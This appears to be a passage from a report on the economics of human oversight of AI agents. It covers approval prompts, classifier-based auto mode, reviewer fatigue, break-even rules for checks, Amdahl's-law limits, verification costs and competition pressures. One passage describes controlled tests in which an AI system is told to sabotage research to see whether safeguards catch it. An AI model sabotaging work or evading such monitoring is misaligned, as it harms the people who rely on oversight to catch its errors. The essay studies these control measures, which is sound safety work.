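| Add friction at important moments | Users write down what they would do before they see the agent's proposal | It slows the work, and users may dislike it |
| Choose decisions carefully | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all its changes together | Someone must decide which actions cannot wait |
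| Monitor the reviewers | Employers plant known errors and see who catches them | This is workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to game the measure |
| Train the reviewers | Programmers regularly write code without the agent | Practice uses up some of the time that the agent saves |
| Manage workload | Reviewers take breaks, change tasks and share long jobs | The employer may need more staff |
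| Design the role | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the work | A programmer working alone has nobody else to review it |

Results from Claude Code suggest that some of these measures would help more than others. Breaks address fatigue, but testers who had seen few prompts still caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Choosing more carefully which decisions people review looks more promising, because users reject plans much more often than commands. Planting errors is practical, since Anthropic has already done it with more than 1,000 people.

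Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that does not require judgement. Auto mode goes further by using a classifier to judge whether the user agreed to an action. Most of the classifier's mistakes in Anthropic's March test were about consent. This is a good reason to keep asking users in doubtful cases, because they know what they meant even if they cannot tell whether a command is safe.

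The paper responds to the objection that human oversight will become obsolete once agents reliably do what people want by arguing that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability. But Anthropic could remove the prompts without a perfectly reliable agent, because it only needed a classifier that caught more mistakes than the people clicking "approve".

Showing that these remedies work would be a better defence of the human reviewer. Anthropic could repeat its experiment with some testers reviewing batches of changes, others writing down their expectations first, and others working on code they own. Even if no group matched the classifier's 89%, human reviewers could still be worth keeping if they caught many of the commands the classifier missed. In the original experiment, people caught six of those 116 commands.

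## Economic models of when a human check survives

In Anthropic's experiment, adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have stopped six more of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Whether that is worth paying for depends partly on how rare such commands are. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer must read about 1,053,000 commands to see 1,053 dangerous ones. If the reviewer is a programmer who earns $60 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each command, the review costs 50 cents a command, or about $88,000 for each additional dangerous command stopped. A company might pay that to avoid losing its customer database, but not an afternoon's work.

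### When a check pays

The same reasoning gives a general rule. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful actions that the person catches, *L* is the loss avoided by catching one, and *c* is the cost of checking one action, including the delay. Engineers use more elaborate versions of this rule to decide how often to inspect railway tracks and drains, and *When Should Users Check?* (2025) draws the analogy with AI agents that stop for confirmation.

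Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, the person catches half of these, and each would have cost $2,000. A check is then worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $1. It costs 50 cents, so it pays. Any one of three changes reverses the answer:

| Situation | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
| More reliable machine: one action in 10,000 is harmful | $0.10 | $0.50 | No |
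| Tired checker: catches 14% instead of 50% | $0.28 | $0.50 | No |
| Faster rival: the delay now loses $1 of business per action | $1.00 | $1.50 | No |

These changes can also reinforce each other, since a more reliable machine may make its checker less attentive. If *p* and *d* both halve, the value of the check falls to a quarter of what it was.

Checking also costs less if people review only consequential actions that are hard to reverse, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends. Anthropic estimates that about eight in 1,000 actions are irreversible, so reviewing only those would cost $4 per 1,000 actions instead of $500. The net saving is smaller because someone still has to decide in advance which actions need approval, keep records of the rest, and repair the damage when an unchecked action goes wrong.

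### Rare catastrophes and who pays for them

A human check can be worth its cost even if it catches nothing for years. Suppose one action in 100 million would cause a $1 billion catastrophe, and reviewers would catch one in ten of these. Each check would then save $1 on average. If each costs 50 cents, a team of 20 people who each make 500 checks a day, 250 days a year, would make 25 million checks in ten years at a cost of $12.5 million. There is a 78% chance that no catastrophic action would occur in that time. A manager reviewing the team's record would probably see ten years of wages and no catastrophe prevented, although the checks would save $25 million on average.

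Now suppose the company would go bankrupt after losing $200 million, and other people would bear the remaining $800 million. The checks save the company itself only $5 million on average, so it is better off dropping them. As its agent improves, the company will want to stop checking once fewer than one in 40 million actions are catastrophic. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would keep checking until fewer than one in 200 million were.

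Nobody could easily tell from experience when the agent had reached either level. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a standard statistical rule to calculate how many flawless results are needed to show that errors are rarer than a given rate. For 95% confidence, the number is about three divided by the rate. For a rate of one in 200 million, that is 600 million actions without a catastrophe, which would take the team of 20 about 240 years to check. Removing the team would therefore require some other argument that the agent was safe.

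### How carefully to check

People can also choose how long to spend on a check. In Lijo's model, a worker receives a draft from an AI system and looks for errors. In one example, finding an error that is there takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with it later takes 600 if nobody finds it. The worker who wastes the least time overall should check for

5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%) minutes

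where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.85% is five divided by the 590 minutes saved by catching an error early. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each one for about 12 minutes. At 2%, four minutes is enough, and below 0.85% checking no longer pays.

In each of the first two cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The worker responds to a better AI system by checking less, so the work gets faster but no more accurate until the system is good enough to need no checking.

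Trusting the system too much wastes more time than it saves. A worker who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% will check each draft for less than a minute. This saves about 12 minutes per draft but wastes 33 minutes on average once the missed errors are counted. A manager who measures only how quickly people finish would reward this worker.

### The limit that human review puts on speed

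Suppose a project takes ten days, two of which are human review. If an AI system does the other eight days' work 20 times faster, the project takes 2 + 8/20 = 2.4 days, which is about 4.2 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast system would leave the two days of review, so the project could never be more than five times faster.

In general, if review takes a fixed share *h* of the original time and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, then

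speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to describe how much a program gains from running on more processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to human effort in AI-assisted work.

Human review can limit the speed-up from AI to far less than the AI's speed suggests. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times. The GDPval paper's figure, which also includes the time experts spend redoing failed work, was only 1.12 to 1.39 times. A more accurate model would leave less work to redo, but the speed-up could not exceed 3.6 times unless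 experts reviewed faster or reviewed less.

The bottleneck makes good reviewers more valuable. Before AI, halving the review time in the ten-day project would have saved one day in ten. With AI, it saves one day in 2.4, so the company has much more reason to hire a skilled reviewer or buy better tools. But the company also has more reason to stop reviewing. Before AI, dropping review would have cut the project from ten days to eight. With AI, it would cut the project from 2.4 days to 0.4, making the project six times faster.

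Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year, that review became a bottleneck, and that customers said many changes were only skimmed. Anthropic responded by adding AI reviewers. An AI review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, according to *Anthropic Just Shipped the Code Reviewer That Catches What Humans Miss* (Dominguez, 2026). If one change in 100 has a bug that would later cost $5,000, a review can save at most $50 per change on average. A $20 AI review would then break even by catching 40% of these bugs, while an hour of an engineer's time at $60 would lose money even if the engineer caught all of them.

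The limit is less strict if stages overlap. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to hardware design, points out that people can check one piece of work while AI produces the next. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the hours of review. A company might use AI to take on more projects instead of finishing each one sooner, but then it has more to review.

### Verification as the scarce input

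Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this bottleneck to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ the checker's experience

A programmer learns within moments whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience helps because an expert can often judge a result before the outcome is known. But experts charge more, and hiring them makes verification more expensive if their wages rise faster than their speed.

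A firm automates a task when a machine is cheaper than a worker, and verifies the result when that costs less than it is willing to spend. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms automate many of these anyway if they expect other people to bear most of the damage from errors. As AI gets cheaper, firms produce more output, but the amount that anyone can rely on grows only as fast as people's capacity to verify it.

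That capacity may shrink, because people gain the experience they need for checking partly by doing the work themselves. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with the time people spend on work or practice, and a fixed share of it fades each year. If people spend half their time on such work and 10% of their experience fades each year, their experience settles at the equivalent of five years' full-time practice. If AI then takes over four-fifths of the work and no other training replaces it, their experience falls to about 2.5 years within a decade. At the same wage, each check then costs twice as much.

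A firm may let this happen even if it understands the problem. Training a junior costs the firm money, and the junior may then leave to check work for a rival, so each firm would prefer that another did the training. Senior staff's corrections can also become training data for the systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues suggest realistic simulations as a substitute for junior work, much like the simulator practice Bainbridge recommended.

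The loss of junior work may have begun. The paper cites a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that those occupations will later lack competent checkers.

The model depends heavily on AI being a poor substitute for human checkers. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI to check AI because it is cheap, and argue that the two systems will share blind spots. They assume that this makes errors much worse, but do not measure the effect. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so AI can do some checking better than humans. If that also proves true for work whose results take years to judge, firms will need much less human verification, and it will not stay scarce.

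### Does oversight capacity keep up with demand?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether human oversight is falling behind in AI research. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company's capacity for oversight is a separate quantity, because it may have skilled reviewers and good tools but not use them.

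Suppose a laboratory's staff spend 500 hours a month reviewing 10,000 changes written by AI agents, or three minutes each. A year later they spend 600 hours a month on 40,000 changes, or 54 seconds each. Review time has increased by a fifth, but oversight may still have fallen behind. If the agents now make far fewer mistakes, though, 54 seconds might be enough.

For this reason Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to use in combination. One tracks how researchers divide their time, including how much of it they spend reviewing AI's work. Another counts the defects in that work and records what kind of review each piece received and whether anyone found the defect before release. A third lists what AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run. Companies could also instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled test and count how often their safeguards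 catch it. Together these would give a laboratory rough estimates of *p*, *d* and *c* for its own work.

The measures have weaknesses, many of them acknowledged in the paper. A defect count leaves out defects that nobody found, and a permission list doesn't show whether people follow its rules. Most of the measures show a problem only after it has developed. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate how much they had automated if they feared regulation.

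Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, instead estimates demand from the volume of text. If 10,000 AI researchers each produced 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, they would write about a trillion a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. People therefore could not read everything, but the estimate probably exaggerates the need for oversight. A research director can supervise staff well by examining the decisions that matter, without reading every note. The harder problem is that people would depend on AI to identify those decisions.

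### The competition argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition will push people out even if many managers would like to keep them. As AI makes better and faster decisions, a firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose business to rivals that do not. Firms will also stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take, before AI can do them. Eventually people could lose most of their influence over the economy without any AI system seizing power.

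A race game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) shows why a firm might drop its checks even if it expects to regret it. In each round, a company moves forward by 1 if it develops AI safely and by 1.5 if it does not. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, an always-safe company moves 9 and an always-unsafe one moves 13.5. Each unsafe choice raises the risk that the company loses everything at the end, but it also moves the company further in that round. A human check can resemble the safe choice in this game, because its cost is immediate while its benefit may come much later.

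Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. People who are losing influence may organise and fight back. The history of the cockpit partly supports this, since the pilots' union delayed the loss of the third crew member but did not prevent it.

Liability is a more direct reply, because it makes the firm bear more of *L*. In the catastrophe example, if the law required the company to insure against the full $1 billion, the insurer would gain $25 million on average from checks that cost $12.5 million, so it would have good reason to insist on them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect firms to pay for control because mistakes are expensive. However, an insurer only needs the check to work, so it would accept a cheaper AI check that caught as much as a person would.

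Customers may also pay extra for human judgement. People still prefer to watch humans play chess, although computers play better. With the more reliable machine in the first table, a check is worth 10 cents and costs 50, so a customer who paid 40 cents more for human approval would cover the difference. But a seller could charge the extra 40 cents and skip the check unless someone audited the checks.

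Regulation that binds every competitor removes the advantage of skipping the check. In the faster-rival case, the cost of a check falls from $1.50 back to 50 cents, making it worthwhile again. Airlines cannot compete by flying with one pilot because none is allowed to. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Such a rule would be weaker if customers could go elsewhere, as traders in German bond futures did. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to protect its citizens' influence.

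Finally, AI tools can make human checks cheaper and better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a cost-benefit decision and cites research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when a mistake looked more serious. Suppose a tool points the reviewer to the one risky line, cutting a check from 30 seconds to six and raising the share of harmful actions caught to 80%. Even with the more reliable machine, the check is now worth 16 cents and costs 10. But if the tool can find the risky line, it may soon be able to block the action without a reviewer.

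Liability and better tools keep work being checked, but they keep humans doing the checking only while people add something that AI does not. Customer demand for human checks and rules requiring them can keep people in the role for longer. Regulation is probably more dependable because it does not require customers to know who did the checking, but a badly written rule may let a person sign off without checking the work.

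### The same pressures in switching, cockpits and trading

| Variable | Telephone switching | Airline cockpits | Securities trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of harm | Machines came to match operators on errors | Self-regulating systems left the engineer less to correct | Computers matched orders successfully from 1980 |
| *d*, share caught | Callers noticed wrong numbers themselves | A third crew member made no clear difference to safety | Nobody could review 1,000 orders a second |
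| *L*, loss avoided | A few wasted moments | Everyone on board | More than $460 million at Knight Capital |
| *c*, cost of checking | Wages, with operators in short supply | $200,000 a year for a third seat on one aircraft | A quarter-second delay that lost trades to faster rivals |
| Share of *L* borne by those in charge | Small, as callers bore the nuisance | Large, as pilots risk their own lives | Mixed, as the flash crash also hurt other traders |
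| *h*, share of time spent waiting | Every call waited for an operator | Almost none | Every order waited for a person |

The two pilots who remain are unusual in that they protect against an enormous loss and the second pilot does not slow the flight. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions may also prevent a large loss, but the agent has to wait for approval, and the wait holds up more work as the agent gets faster.

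The table does not test the rule, because fitting a formula to known outcomes is easy. The rule also does not explain timing. AT&T kept its operators for years partly because billing and numbering depended on them, and none of the six variables includes the cost of reorganising a business.

### Assumptions that still need testing

The break-even rule assumes that a company knows how often its agent does harm and how much the harm would cost. It also puts every loss in money, which is hard to do for a death or a permanent loss of control over AI. The simplest form of the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* takes wages and checking budgets as given. The model's forecast of a widening gap depends on how fast experience fades.

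Researchers have tested parts of the other models, but on AI systems instead of people. In Lijo's test, an AI reviewer checked briefs against company filings, with nine figures in each brief. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This supports the prediction about trusting a system too much. But as the stated error rate rose, the reviewer switched abruptly from little checking to a lot, while the model predicts a gradual increase. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of AI models gained less speed than Amdahl's law allows, even on work that was easy to divide.

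*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight is older than agents that can work alone for long periods. Anthropic's experiment with testers is more recent, but it measured only *d*, and only for obviously dangerous commands. An employer could estimate the rest by letting a random sample of low-risk work through without review, recording what each mistake cost to fix, and comparing that with the cost of the reviewers' time. This would not work for catastrophes, because a sample would contain too few of them and the employer could not risk letting one through.
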